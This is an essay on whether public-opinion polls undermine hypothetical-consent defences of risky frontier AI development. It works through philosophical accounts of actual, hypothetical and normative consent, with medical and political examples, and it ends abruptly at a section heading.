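# Public opinion evidence as a test of hypothetical consent claims about AI development

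## The claim that people would consent to the risks of AI

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Some defences of risky AI development rely on it. The leading AI companies are building systems that their own chief executives say could do enormous harm, and they have not obtained permission from the people who would be harmed. A defender can answer that those people would accept the risk if they were asked, if they knew more, or if they reasoned well. In polls of large samples of the public, majorities say that AI is moving too fast and that governments should regulate it. Whether these findings weaken the defender's answer depends largely on which of the three conditions it uses.

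*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the release of a new AI model to a risk proposed by a taxi driver. A passenger is crossing town with two close family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who had to decide in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Both weigh a benefit against a far larger possible loss. The gain from a new model would be larger than five minutes, but the loss would fall on some eight billion people, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of catastrophe. The driver also asked the passenger, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has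 asked very few or none of the people at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman's duty of restraint is stronger than the driver's.

Häggström also thinks the executives can't claim to be unaware of the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us." Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a 2023 open letter about extinction from AI.

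Suppose the taxi driver had accelerated without saying anything and claimed afterward that the passengers would surely have agreed. That is a claim of hypothetical consent. It is false, and the driver could have found that out by asking them.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

In his entry on consent in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the political philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes actual consent from hypothetical consent. A person gives actual consent by doing something that counts as consenting. Consent is express when, for example, a patient signs a form or a committee member raises a hand. It is tacit when a person makes a morally significant choice without saying yes, perhaps by keeping silent, in a situation where the choice is clear and unforced.

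On Simmons's definition, it is hard to argue that the public has tacitly consented to AI development by using AI products, as some people claim. Someone who asks a chatbot to edit a cover letter is not choosing whether a company should build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many users would also be at a disadvantage at work if they stopped using these products, and people who have never used a chatbot face the same risk. Green (2023) makes this last point in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* with the example of a self-driving car, whose buyer signs papers but which may hit a pedestrian who never agreed to anything.

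Hypothetical consent involves no act of consent, only a prediction or theory about what someone would do. Simmons distinguishes what fully rational people would agree to, what real people would have agreed to had someone pressed them, and what real people would have agreed to had they been able. The standard example of the third kind is an unconscious accident victim, whom doctors operate on because the patient would presumably say yes if awake. Simmons thinks that only this third kind of appeal justifies anything by consent, and that the other two are indirect ways of showing that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whatever anyone consents to. This view makes it harder to defend AI development by appeal to hypothetical consent, because most of the people at risk from AI are able to say whether they consent.

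Simmons also lists conditions for binding consent. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent and act voluntarily. What they consent to must also be acceptable, which is why most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to let oneself be killed. The intention condition means that a poll cannot itself obtain consent, because someone who tells an interviewer that the risks of AI are worth running is reporting an opinion, not granting permission. Even a unanimous yes would only be evidence about whether people would consent.

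### Why defenders turn to the hypothetical kind

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, argued that consent is the most promising justification for centralized decisions that impose risks, but that actual consent is impossible to obtain when a decision affects large numbers of people. MacLean therefore turned to what a reasonable person would agree to. Green also sees a problem with asking everyone, calling a detailed consent form for every American "incredibly impractical".

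A bigger problem than practicality is that consent in medicine includes a veto. If the patient refuses, the operation does not happen. An encyclopedia entry, *Risk Ethics*, traces what would follow if every member of a society could veto every risk. Hardly anyone could site a factory whose fumes might bother the neighbours, however much the rest of the country needed it. Driving would also be in doubt, since each trip puts pedestrians at some tiny risk. A few objectors could bring about a "society of stalemates".

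Häggström reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson drew from this in 2006. If every affected person has a veto, large projects are in effect forbidden, and Häggström adds that so is the technological progress that has made the world rich. If people lack a veto, some bear the risk without agreeing to it, and Hansson thinks it wrong to still call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The closest precedent Häggström finds is perhaps geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which would also affect nearly everyone on the planet.

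An appeal to hypothetical consent lets defenders of AI development say that the project respects the will of the people it endangers, without having to ask everyone or let a single objector block it. Social contract theorists have long argued this way, most famously John Rawls, who considered what principles people would choose in an "original position" where they did not know their own place in society. *Risk Ethics* is sceptical about using the method here, because none of the ideal situations that these theorists have constructed seems to have made judgements about risk any easier or less dependent on disputed values. Häggström grants that the medical notion of consent fits large engineering projects badly, but he calls for actual collective consent rather than hypothetical consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. He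 wrote that there was none of this in August 2025.

### Three versions of the claim

A defender who appeals to hypothetical consent needs to specify the conditions under which people would agree. Philosophers use "idealization" to mean replacing a person's actual answer with the answer that person would give under better conditions. Versions of the claim differ in how much idealization they involve.

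*Consent if asked* is the claim that people as they now are would agree to the risk if someone asked them. Applied to AI, it predicts that if OpenAI asked the public tomorrow for permission to build superintelligence, people would say yes, given the chance of disaster and the likely benefits. It would count against this prediction if researchers put that question to a representative sample and most people refused.

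The question has to state the risk, though, which is harder than it looks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would tolerate before wanting development to stop, and gave 2 percent as his own. Häggström warns against applying such a number to one product at a time. If each release independently carries a 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the thirty-fifth, so someone who would accept a single release might well refuse the series.

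*Consent if informed* is the claim that people would agree if they knew the relevant facts, with their values unchanged. An example is "People who understood what AI could do for medicine, and how probable specialists think a catastrophe is, would accept the risk." Opposition from the general public does not refute this claim, because it is about people who know more than most respondents do. Evidence against it would be people who learn the facts and still refuse, or a finding that well-informed people object as often as everyone else. Information might even increase opposition. The claim also depends heavily on which facts are relevant and who chooses them.

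*Consent if fully rational* is the claim that people would agree if they also reasoned without error. An AI version might be that anyone who knew the facts, weighed the probabilities consistently and kept vivid images of disaster in proportion would see that the gamble is worth taking. Nobody is fully rational, so the evidence has to be indirect. A defender of the claim names an error, and an experimenter tries to correct it, for example by explaining the arithmetic, or by presenting the same choice in two equivalent ways and pointing out any inconsistency. If people correct the mistake and still refuse, the claim loses support. It loses more if their refusal rests on something that isn't a mistake, such as the conviction that no company may gamble with other people's children. If the defender responds to every such result by supposing another, unnamed error, evidence can no longer test the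 claim.

As the consent claim becomes more idealized, it gets harder to refute with polls, but it also has less to do with anything actual people have said. MacLean identified a similar tradeoff in 1982 among three models of consent, where the more powerful models were also more controversial.

### Every person or most people

Any of these claims can be about everyone whom AI puts at risk or only about a majority of them. The claim about everyone is very easy to refute, because one settled, informed refusal is enough, and Häggström has given one. He declines to name his own Faust parameter but puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages, and he considers the companies' course morally impermissible. Neither consent if asked nor consent if informed is true of him. A defender of consent if fully rational can still say that Häggström has reasoned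 badly, but must then say where. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also called on Washington to back an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang 2026). Wanting a slower pace is not the same as refusing the risk outright, and some of those employees might accept it on better terms. But even if nearly everyone consented, the claim about everyone would still be false, since one refusal per million people would mean 8,000 refusals among eight billion.

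If the claim is only that most people would consent, individual objectors do not refute it, and only evidence about majorities can test it. This version of the claim also justifies less. Informed consent matters because it ensures that nobody bears a risk against their will, and a majority's willingness does not ensure this for the minority. Simmons points out that the authority of majorities over us seems to depend on our own prior consent to be governed by them. The defender must therefore also explain why a majority's willingness permits a company to endanger the minority. An actual vote might provide a reason, but a forecast of how people would vote does so less easily. The defender must also say which majority is meant, since Americans, for example, are only about 4 percent of the people at risk.

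Evidence about majorities comes from representative surveys, in which the respondents resemble the whole population in the respects that matter. The most dependable way to achieve this is to choose people at random, with everyone in the population having a known chance of selection. Pollsters then usually weight the answers, counting those from under-represented groups a little more. Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error measures how large that difference is likely to be. At the usual 95 percent level, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points, which means that if pollsters repeatedly drew samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would fall within 3 points of the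 true figure. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 can represent 300 million people, and quadrupling the sample only halves the margin. If 40 percent of such a sample accepted the risks of AI, that result would be very unlikely to occur by chance if a majority of the population accepted them. But the margin of error doesn't account for people who decline to answer, samples made up of volunteers, or questions whose wording favours one reply.

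### Who says that people would consent

Few people state the claim outright. The heads of the AI companies, who are best placed to make it, argue from the technology's benefits and say that the public should have more influence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, predicts widespread flourishing and more meaningful lives for most people, and says that democratic processes, not just AI labs, should make key decisions about AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that society must have a say in its use. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026 and written by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", within limits on how capable superintelligence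 becomes relative to people. None of the three says in these pieces that the public would agree to the risk. Amodei told CBS News in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied that no one had (Fortune, 2025).

Critics discuss consent more often, and they deny that anyone has given it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that the companies have never asked the public, and quotes Altman as saying that an outsider would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me". Green writes that society certainly does not consent to AI doomsday scenarios. This is surely true of doomsday itself, but the disputed claim is that people would consent to a chance of it for the sake of something good, and people accept small chances of death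 whenever they get into a car.

Some critics would make public support a condition of going ahead. On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized a public call for a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories, who number more than 50,000 according to the AI Safety Newsletter, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". The one-sentence statement does not specify how to measure buy-in, or in which countries. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that AI developers never asked humanity whether this was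 all right, whereas the institute did and heard that it was not. His remark contradicts the claim that people would consent if asked, but the evidence for it was a poll of Americans only, 64 percent of whom wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Landemore and Tang would consult more widely, through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and sets the pace of the most advanced AI.

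Anyone who wants to test the claim that people would consent therefore usually has to construct it first from an argument about people's interests. The argument starts from the premise that advanced AI is a good bet for the people it endangers, because the prospect of cures, longer lives and wealth outweighs some chance of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition supports a premise of this kind. To reach hypothetical consent, a defender must add a second premise, that people who are informed and thinking clearly agree to what is a good bet for them. The executives assert something like the first premise but not the second, so critics should not attribute the second to them.

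A defender of AI development can hold that a risk is permissible whenever it is worth it for the person who bears it, without claiming that the person would consent. *Risk Ethics* describes a principle of this sort, on which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if a greater benefit to that same person outweighs it. A poll in which most people reject the bet does not refute this defence, though it may cast doubt on whether the bet is as good for them as the defender thinks. The poll directly tests the defence only if the defender also claims that the people at risk would agree. There is a strong temptation to add that claim, because hardly anyone thinks that a surgeon may operate on an unwilling adult merely because the operation is a good bet.

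## Does stated opposition defeat a claim about what people would accept?

If a patient has refused an operation, it hardly matters that the patient might have agreed on another day. Critics of the AI companies can reason about the public in the same way:

1. Most people say no when someone asks whether they accept the risks of advanced AI.
2. A person's actual no outranks a prediction that the same person would say yes under other conditions.
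3. Therefore the prediction that people would say yes does nothing to justify exposing them to the risk.

This argument from opposition needs only its first step to defeat a claim of consent if asked. Claims of consent if informed or consent if fully rational could be true even if most people now say no. A critic who dismisses those claims because of a poll also needs step 2, a moral principle that no poll can establish.

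Step 2 is false as a general rule. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a person who is about to cross a bridge, unaware that it is unstable. A bystander knows but shares no language with the walker, and so grabs them to stop them crossing. Restraining someone usually requires their consent, and the walker is refusing. Yet the bystander seems to do nothing wrong, because the walker would want to stop if they knew about the bridge.

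The case is easy to accept because there is no time to explain and the restraint protects the walker from a danger. With AI there is time to explain, and the companies are the ones leading people onto the bridge. So a narrower version of step 2 might survive, in which an actual no outranks a predicted yes at least when people could still be asked and the act would endanger them. Whether it does depends on what gives a predicted yes moral force, and some philosophers think it has none.

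### Two objections to hypothetical consent

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who criticized Rawls for using an imagined agreement to justify principles of justice. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this objection the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it, and gives an example. If a homeowner agrees to pay someone $25 to weed a garden, the weeder has a right to the money once the work is done. But if someone weeds the garden without asking and then demands $25 on the ground that the homeowner would have agreed to that price, the weeder has no right to the money, even if the homeowner would have agreed.

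Enoch explains the objection by comparing consent to other powers, which have their usual effects only when someone exercises them. Water that would have been there under other circumstances doesn't relieve thirst, and a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. If the objection is right, AI companies would lack permission even if people would consent if asked, like the weeder who correctly predicted the homeowner's answer but never asked.

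Dworkin also raised a second objection. There must be reasons why someone would have agreed to a rule, and those reasons may show that it is fair to enforce the rule, but then the imagined agreement adds nothing to them. Enoch turns this into what he calls the transitivity argument, which in slightly simplified form goes as follows:

1. An act is permissible in virtue of a person's hypothetical consent.
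2. The person would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the act is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the act.

People's reasons for accepting the risk from AI might be cures for diseases, longer lives and greater wealth. If these benefits are enough to make the risk permissible, the defender can cite them directly without appealing to consent. The defence is then only that AI is a good bet for the people it endangers. If the benefits are not enough, it is unclear what hypothetical consent, given for the same reasons, could add.

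Even if the argument is sound, hypothetical consent can still serve as evidence. Enoch compares it to asking "What would Jesus do?" People can use that question as a guide without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, if well-informed people would accept the risks of AI, that might be a sign that the benefits outweigh them. But someone who appeals to consent usually wants more than a sign that a project is worthwhile, because consent is supposed to matter even when the person giving it is wrong about what is good for them.

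Together the objections form a dilemma. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished theories in which consent shows that a person's will is engaged from theories in which it shows that the person has good reasons. If the appeal is to the will, it faces Dworkin's first objection, because hypothetical consent shows only that the will would have been engaged. If the appeal is to reasons, the transitivity argument applies, and the reasons can provide the justification without consent.

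### Why it may not matter what the reasons are

Enoch accepts the transitivity argument through its fourth step but denies that the fifth follows. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Biological facts hold in virtue of chemical facts, which hold in virtue of physical ones, but it doesn't follow that chemistry explains nothing in biology. Solubility in water is what philosophers call multiply realizable, meaning that several different physical structures can make a substance soluble. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, the best explanation of the effect is that the substance was soluble, and naming the particular structure would only add irrelevant detail.

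Hypothetical consent may be like solubility, a disposition that can have different underlying causes. An unconscious patient might have agreed to a blood transfusion out of fear of death, love of life, duty to family or blind trust in doctors. If doctors may go ahead in all of these cases, but not when the patient would have refused, then the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed, for whatever reason. Actual consent works the same way, since a surgeon with a signed consent form does not usually need to know why the patient signed.

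The reply works better for some versions of the consent claim than for others. Enoch thinks it may succeed when the claim is about what a person would choose if conscious or well informed, because then we care what the person would choose and not why. It may fail when the claim is about what a person would choose if rational. Asking what someone would agree to if rational may amount to asking what there is good reason to agree to, and then the claim rests on those reasons rather than on consent. Enoch adds that this may not apply if being rational only means choosing effective means to one's own ends. So a defender of AI development has a stronger case by appealing to what informed people would accept. They might accept the risk because they have a sick child, trust engineers or are curious, and the defender would not need to know which. But a defender who claims that fully rational people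 would accept the risk has to explain why accepting it would be rational, and will end up listing the benefits of AI.

This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could make a moral difference. Enoch uses a set of medical cases to argue that it sometimes does.

### Five patients

Five patients each need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are conscious and refuse it, one because of her religious commitments as a Christian Scientist and the other because he is anxious about needles. Another two are unconscious but have the same objections and would refuse if awake. The fifth, who serves as a control, is also unconscious but would happily agree.

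Enoch judges that doctors may give blood to the control patient and to the unconscious patient who is anxious about needles. He is not sure about the other three cases. But he is sure that transfusing the Christian Scientist is more troubling than transfusing the anxious patient, whether both are conscious or both are unconscious.

The difference between the two unconscious patients is hard to explain. We can't appeal to what they would say if awake, because both would refuse. We can't appeal to what they would say if perfectly rational either, since we can suppose that perfect rationality would remove both the faith and the anxiety. Perhaps the difference is that the anxious patient will be glad afterward and the Christian Scientist will be distressed. But suppose her religion forbids her to accept blood without teaching that it is bad to have received it, so she wakes up content. Enoch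 thinks the difference remains even then.

Enoch's explanation is that the two objections differ in depth. The anxious patient does not want the transfusion, but would probably like to be rid of the anxiety and does not want it to decide what happens. The Christian Scientist does not want the transfusion and wants to go on not wanting it, because the commitment is part of who she is. Enoch takes this idea of desires about one's own desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Overriding a commitment that a person endorses in this way is "an assault on her very self", but overriding a fear that she disowns is not. Fainting would therefore remove the doctors' main problem with the anxious patient, but they would still have to decide whether to violate the Christian Scientist's religion if she fainted.

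An example from Enoch suggests that both deep commitments and hypothetical consent count. An unconscious Christian Scientist is as devout as any other, but is weak-willed and would have begged for blood if awake and facing death. The patient's commitment counts against the transfusion, and the patient's hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch is unsure what doctors should do, but thinks the case differs both from that of a steadfast believer and from that of a patient without the faith.

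A prediction that people would accept the risks of AI could be true in this weak-willed way. For example, someone with terminal cancer might always have believed that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. If an AI company offered this person a cure in exchange for permission to run a risk of catastrophe, they might well say yes. The company would have predicted this correctly, even though saying yes goes against what the person most deeply believes.

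### Having the last say and living by one's commitments

Enoch asks why actual consent matters in order to find out when hypothetical consent can replace it. The five patients give part of the answer, and a family dinner gives more of it. A daughter who worries about her father's health refuses to pass him the salt. He appreciates her concern, explains that he knows the medical facts, and asks again. If she still refuses, she wrongs him slightly, even though he has no deep commitment to salt, because the salt in his dinner is his decision.

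Consent therefore protects two things. Sovereignty, in Enoch's sense, is a person's having the last say over a matter that is theirs to decide. Non-alienation is a person's being treated in line with the commitments they identify with. A transfusion would offend against them as follows:

| Patient | Against sovereignty | Against non-alienation |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes |
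| Conscious, anxious about needles | Yes | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes |
| Unconscious, anxious about needles | No | No |
| Unconscious, no objection | No | No |

Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because asking what people would agree to is often a good way to find out what their commitments require. But it cannot serve sovereignty, because if a decision is mine and I have made it, what I would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Enoch allows that an editor who fixes an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting the composer's sovereignty. But if the composer insists that it is not a slip, an editor who changes it can no longer claim to be doing so, even if the change would make the score truer to the composer's musical commitments.

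The narrower version of step 2 is justified because a person's actual refusal overrides a prediction that they would consent, whenever they have the final say over the matter. Sex is the clearest case, because once someone has refused, nothing about what they would have said under other conditions can make it permissible.

Enoch applies the distinction to politics at the end of the paper. People who care about political freedom care about both values, but Enoch is especially confident that they care about sovereignty, since politics is partly about who gets to decide. Suppose two sides are deadlocked and one forces its policy on the other, claiming that the losers lose no freedom because the policy fits their own deeper commitments. Enoch calls this idea "entirely ludicrous". He concedes that the fit would count in favour of the arrangement, but a dictator who governed in line with everyone's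 deepest commitments would still be a dictator. He concludes that attempts to ground legitimate political authority in hypothetical consent are "hopeless". *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) makes a similar point about single policies. If the state enforces a policy without my actual consent, it may infringe my sovereignty even when the policy is justifiable to me and fits my commitments.

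### Whose decision is it?

Enoch does not discuss AI in either paper. To apply the distinction to AI, we first have to ask whether the people exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe have the last say over that risk.

A risk to someone's life isn't enough to give that person a veto over AI development, because then everyone would also have a veto over other people's driving. Perhaps each person has a veto only over grave risks. Häggström puts the present risk of death from AI in the double digits, as a percentage, which is more like the risk from dangerous surgery than the risk from a passing car. Whether each person has a veto would then depend on the size of the risk, which is one of the things people disagree about.

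The other possibility is that people have the last say together, as citizens do over whether their country goes to war. Häggström seems to have this kind of authority in mind when he calls for elections about AI. He thinks going ahead without democratic consent would be unjust even if no catastrophe followed, because AI is likely to disrupt the whole labour market. Truthdig's complaint that the companies never asked people whether they wanted chatbots is also about sovereignty. It would hold even if chatbots were good for everyone, just as the father can object to his daughter's behaviour even if less salt would be good for him.

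On either view, hypothetical consent cannot replace a decision that belongs to other people. If the people a company endangers actually refuse, it cannot claim to be respecting their will. The company might still argue that the benefits of AI are large enough to justify overriding them. Enoch similarly leaves open whether doctors may save a conscious patient who refuses blood. But a company that argued this way would be admitting that it was overriding people, which the appeal to hypothetical consent was meant to avoid.

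Opposition in polls also matters less here than the argument from opposition assumes. If a decision belongs to the public, a company needs the public's permission, and people's failure to object does not count as permission. The companies would therefore lack permission to build superintelligence even if nobody had ever heard of it. Polls can add evidence that the companies would not get permission if they asked.

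If non-alienation is what matters, we need to know what people's opposition expresses. Suppose a parent opposes superintelligence because she is convinced that nobody may stake children's lives on an experiment, and she would be ashamed to lose that conviction. Another person opposes it after watching a frightening film, but considers the fear silly and would like to be rid of it. Both might give the same survey answer, but only the parent is like the Christian Scientist.

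Opposition to AI can come from fear without being shallow. People usually endorse their fear of death, and it is one reason an unconscious patient might want a transfusion. Checking whether people give the same answer a year later helps little, because someone can have a lifelong fear of needles that they wish they didn't have. It would be better to ask respondents whether they want their worry about AI to influence what governments do. The same test applies to support for AI, which may rest on enthusiasm that people would reject on reflection.

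Endorsement has its limits too. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes someone whose family punished them for seeking anything for their own enjoyment, and who now offers a visitor an ornament. The giver sincerely endorses this self-denial, yet it seems wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer. Enoch discusses related cases of adaptive preferences, like that of the fox in the fable who stops wanting the grapes it can't reach, and argues that preferences are less autonomous when injustice has shaped them. Someone might accept the risks of AI only because the companies seem unstoppable. If the companies wronged that person by taking the decision out of public hands, they can't claim much support from that person's resignation.

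It is also unclear who should judge which of people's commitments are deep. Enoch notes that we may not want the state to make this judgment about its citizens. An AI company is a worse candidate because it stands to profit from the judgment.

### Can a refusal be void?

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, disputes the assumption made so far that a refusal counts whatever its motive. Everyone agrees that consent can be void, as when someone says yes at gunpoint. But consent theories of authority place no conditions on refusal, so even the most spiteful refusal keeps a person free of another's authority. Estlund sees no good reason to treat consent and refusal differently in this way.

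In Estlund's main example, after a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured orders a passenger named Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. His refusal is wrong, and Estlund finds it implausible that Joe could escape the duty to obey her just by being "despicable". The duty would survive small mistakes on her part, such as sending Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water. Under Estlund's theory, which he calls "normative consent", a refusal is void in some cases where it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, and the person comes under that authority just as if they had agreed. This is a form of hypothetical consent, and it applies even if nobody has asked for the person's consent.

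A defender of AI could try to use this theory to discount the polls, by arguing that people who oppose advanced AI are wrong to withhold their consent because a halt would leave millions to die of diseases that AI could cure. The defender would first have to show that refusing is wrong, which is difficult when the person refusing is a parent who does not want strangers to gamble with a child's life.

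Even if the public is wrong to refuse, Estlund's theory doesn't show that its refusal is void, because he doesn't think every wrongful refusal is. If you have often lent me your car and I won't lend you mine for a trip to the cinema, I act wrongly, but you still may not take it. A wrongful refusal of sex also keeps its full force. By contrast, if my roommate never lets me play the stereo, I may eventually play it anyway. Estlund suggests that the difference may be whether ignoring the refusal would permit interference with someone's person or property, though he doubts that this draws the line in quite the right place. He points out that authority is a special case, because voiding a refusal of authority only gives someone a duty to obey and "does not permit anyone to do anything". AI companies need the public's permission to put lives at risk, not its obedience, and risking lives is a much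 more serious interference than borrowing a car. The stereo case is the defender's best precedent, since a public that vetoed every new technology might be abusing its right to object, but playing a stereo doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

Other philosophers doubt that the theory works even for authority. Hagemeier (2022) argues that a void refusal is ineffective but does not turn into consent. For AI, this would mean that voiding the public's refusal still leaves the companies without its consent. In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank poses a dilemma. If a duty already covers exactly what a person would be agreeing to, consent is superfluous, just as nobody needs to agree not to kill for pleasure. If the duty is less specific, the person may choose how to fulfil it. Someone who has promised to lend the neighbours a tool every month may decide which tool to lend. Similarly, a duty to help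 cure disease would not require anyone to accept a race to superintelligence, because people could fulfil it by funding medical research or supporting slower development. Edmundson (2011) argues more generally that consent theories, including normative consent, share too few of the virtues of willing agreement to show that citizens must obey the state.

Manson shows how far the theory of normative consent might reach outside politics by examining what it would mean for organ donation. In an ordinary opt-out system, the state presumes that people agree to donate their organs after death unless they have objected. Normative consent would be much more radical, because it rejects the assumption that using the organs without consent is prohibited.

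Estlund also has to answer the transitivity objection, which is that whatever prior facts make it wrong to refuse consent might establish the authority directly. He replies that a sufficient moral basis for a duty to consent need not be a sufficient moral basis for authority. A passenger may have a duty to agree to follow the driver's requests about looking after the car because refusing would be so rude, but the rudeness is not what gives the driver authority. Enoch is not persuaded, and considers normative consent especially vulnerable to the objection because the condition it imagines, that the person does what they ought to do, is itself a moral one.

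### Justifying a rule without binding anyone

Stark defends hypothetical consent differently. She agrees that the weeder has no right to the $25, but thinks that critics expect hypothetical consent to show that a particular person must obey a political principle, when its defenders mostly use it to show only that the principle is justified. A government can be justified without everyone having to obey it. For example, the government of Canada may be legitimate even though a citizen of the United States does not have to obey its laws. In Stark's view, if ideally rational people who know what is relevant would choose a principle, then actual people have a reason to adopt it. Something else, such as Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions, must explain why they are bound by it.

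Stark also argues that the imagined choice is a necessary part of the argument, not just an illustration of it. In Rawls's theory, she says, principles are just because idealized people would choose them under fair conditions, and not the other way around.

If this is right, hypothetical consent might help justify a general rule about AI, for instance that a society may run a small risk of catastrophe for large benefits that everyone will share. A poll showing that most people are opposed would not refute this justification, because the justification concerns what idealized people would choose. But it would not permit a company to impose the risk on people who refuse. Stark writes that only actual consent "sanctions coercion", and that a person who undergoes surgery against their will does not undergo it voluntarily, however good their reasons for having it. The consent claim is meant to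 show that the companies may expose particular people to the risk, so justifying a general rule is not enough.

Enoch says he is unconvinced by Stark's account of what hypothetical consent does in politics, though he does not give his reasons. Simmons, as Stark acknowledges, rejects her equation of a justified arrangement with a legitimate one. A further difficulty for AI is that the result depends on how a theorist describes the idealized people. If they want the largest average gain, they may accept a small chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, but if they want above all to avoid the worst outcome, they will refuse. Actual people disagree about which attitude to take, so a theorist who builds one into the description is taking a side in that disagreement.

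### Three gaps between a poll answer and a refusal

Even if the people exposed to AI risk have the final say over it, a critic who cites opposition in polls must still show, for step 1 of the argument, that an answer to a pollster amounts to a refusal. A poll answer falls short of a refusal in three ways.

Most polls about AI ask about policy, such as whether development is too fast or whether the government should regulate it, rather than whether respondents accept a risk to themselves. A person's policy views may not show whether they accept the risk. Some people who want strict rules would accept whatever risk remained once the rules were in place. Other people may distrust regulators and oppose new rules, but still object to a company endangering their families.

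Better questions can largely close this gap. A website called *Should we build ASI* asks visitors to imagine a global vote on superintelligence, which experts will build only if a majority says yes. If it is built, there is a 90 percent chance of a utopia without disease, in which everyone is richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10 percent chance that everyone is killed. Nobody who answers can overlook the risk to their own life. The odds are invented, though, and someone who refuses a 10 percent risk might accept a 1 percent risk. A survey could ask each respondent about several probabilities and find the level of risk at which their answer changes, in effect measuring their Faust parameter.

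Poll respondents are also voicing an opinion rather than exercising a right. When a patient refuses surgery, it becomes wrong for the surgeon to go ahead. Someone who tells an interviewer that superintelligence is a bad idea does not expect the answer to forbid anything, and might think harder about it if it did. Since support in a poll does not count as permission, it would be inconsistent to count opposition as refusal.

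Pollsters can narrow the gap between stated opposition and refusal by asking how people would vote in a binding referendum, or who ought to make the decision. But the answers would still only predict what people would do if they had the power to refuse, so the critic's "actual no" is also partly hypothetical. It idealizes people less than a claim about what they would accept if informed, because it leaves their knowledge and reasoning as they are. The critic is also in a better position than the defender, because the companies need permission and people can withhold it without refusing. Only a real decision, such as a referendum or an election fought over the issue, would turn opposition into refusal.

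Finally, a poll describes a sample, not each person. For a claim about most people, random sampling in enough countries can solve this problem. But if each person must decide for themselves, no rewording of the poll question will help, because a finding that 70 percent of people are opposed does not show whether a particular person is. Someone would have to ask everyone, and some would presumably refuse. The companies could not then expose only those who had agreed to the risk, since an AI catastrophe would kill both groups.

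## Can opposition be discounted because people are uninformed or irrational?

People often refuse things they would accept if they knew more. A patient who thinks that a general anaesthetic kills one person in ten may turn down a minor operation, then agree to it after learning that the risk for healthy people is about one in 100,000. The patient had been objecting to a far more dangerous operation than the one on offer. A defender of AI development can make a similar argument about people who tell pollsters that they oppose superintelligence.

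Enoch adapted the unstable bridge case from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that turning the walker back when there is no time to warn them does not really infringe their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill's next sentence helps the defender less. Mill held that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person at risk can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others may warn them but not stop them. He made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. An AI catastrophe is possible but not certain, so Mill's view suggests telling people about the danger and letting them judge. If they still object, the defender can discount the objection only by arguing that they cannot think clearly about AI.

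### When is it fair to replace someone's answer?

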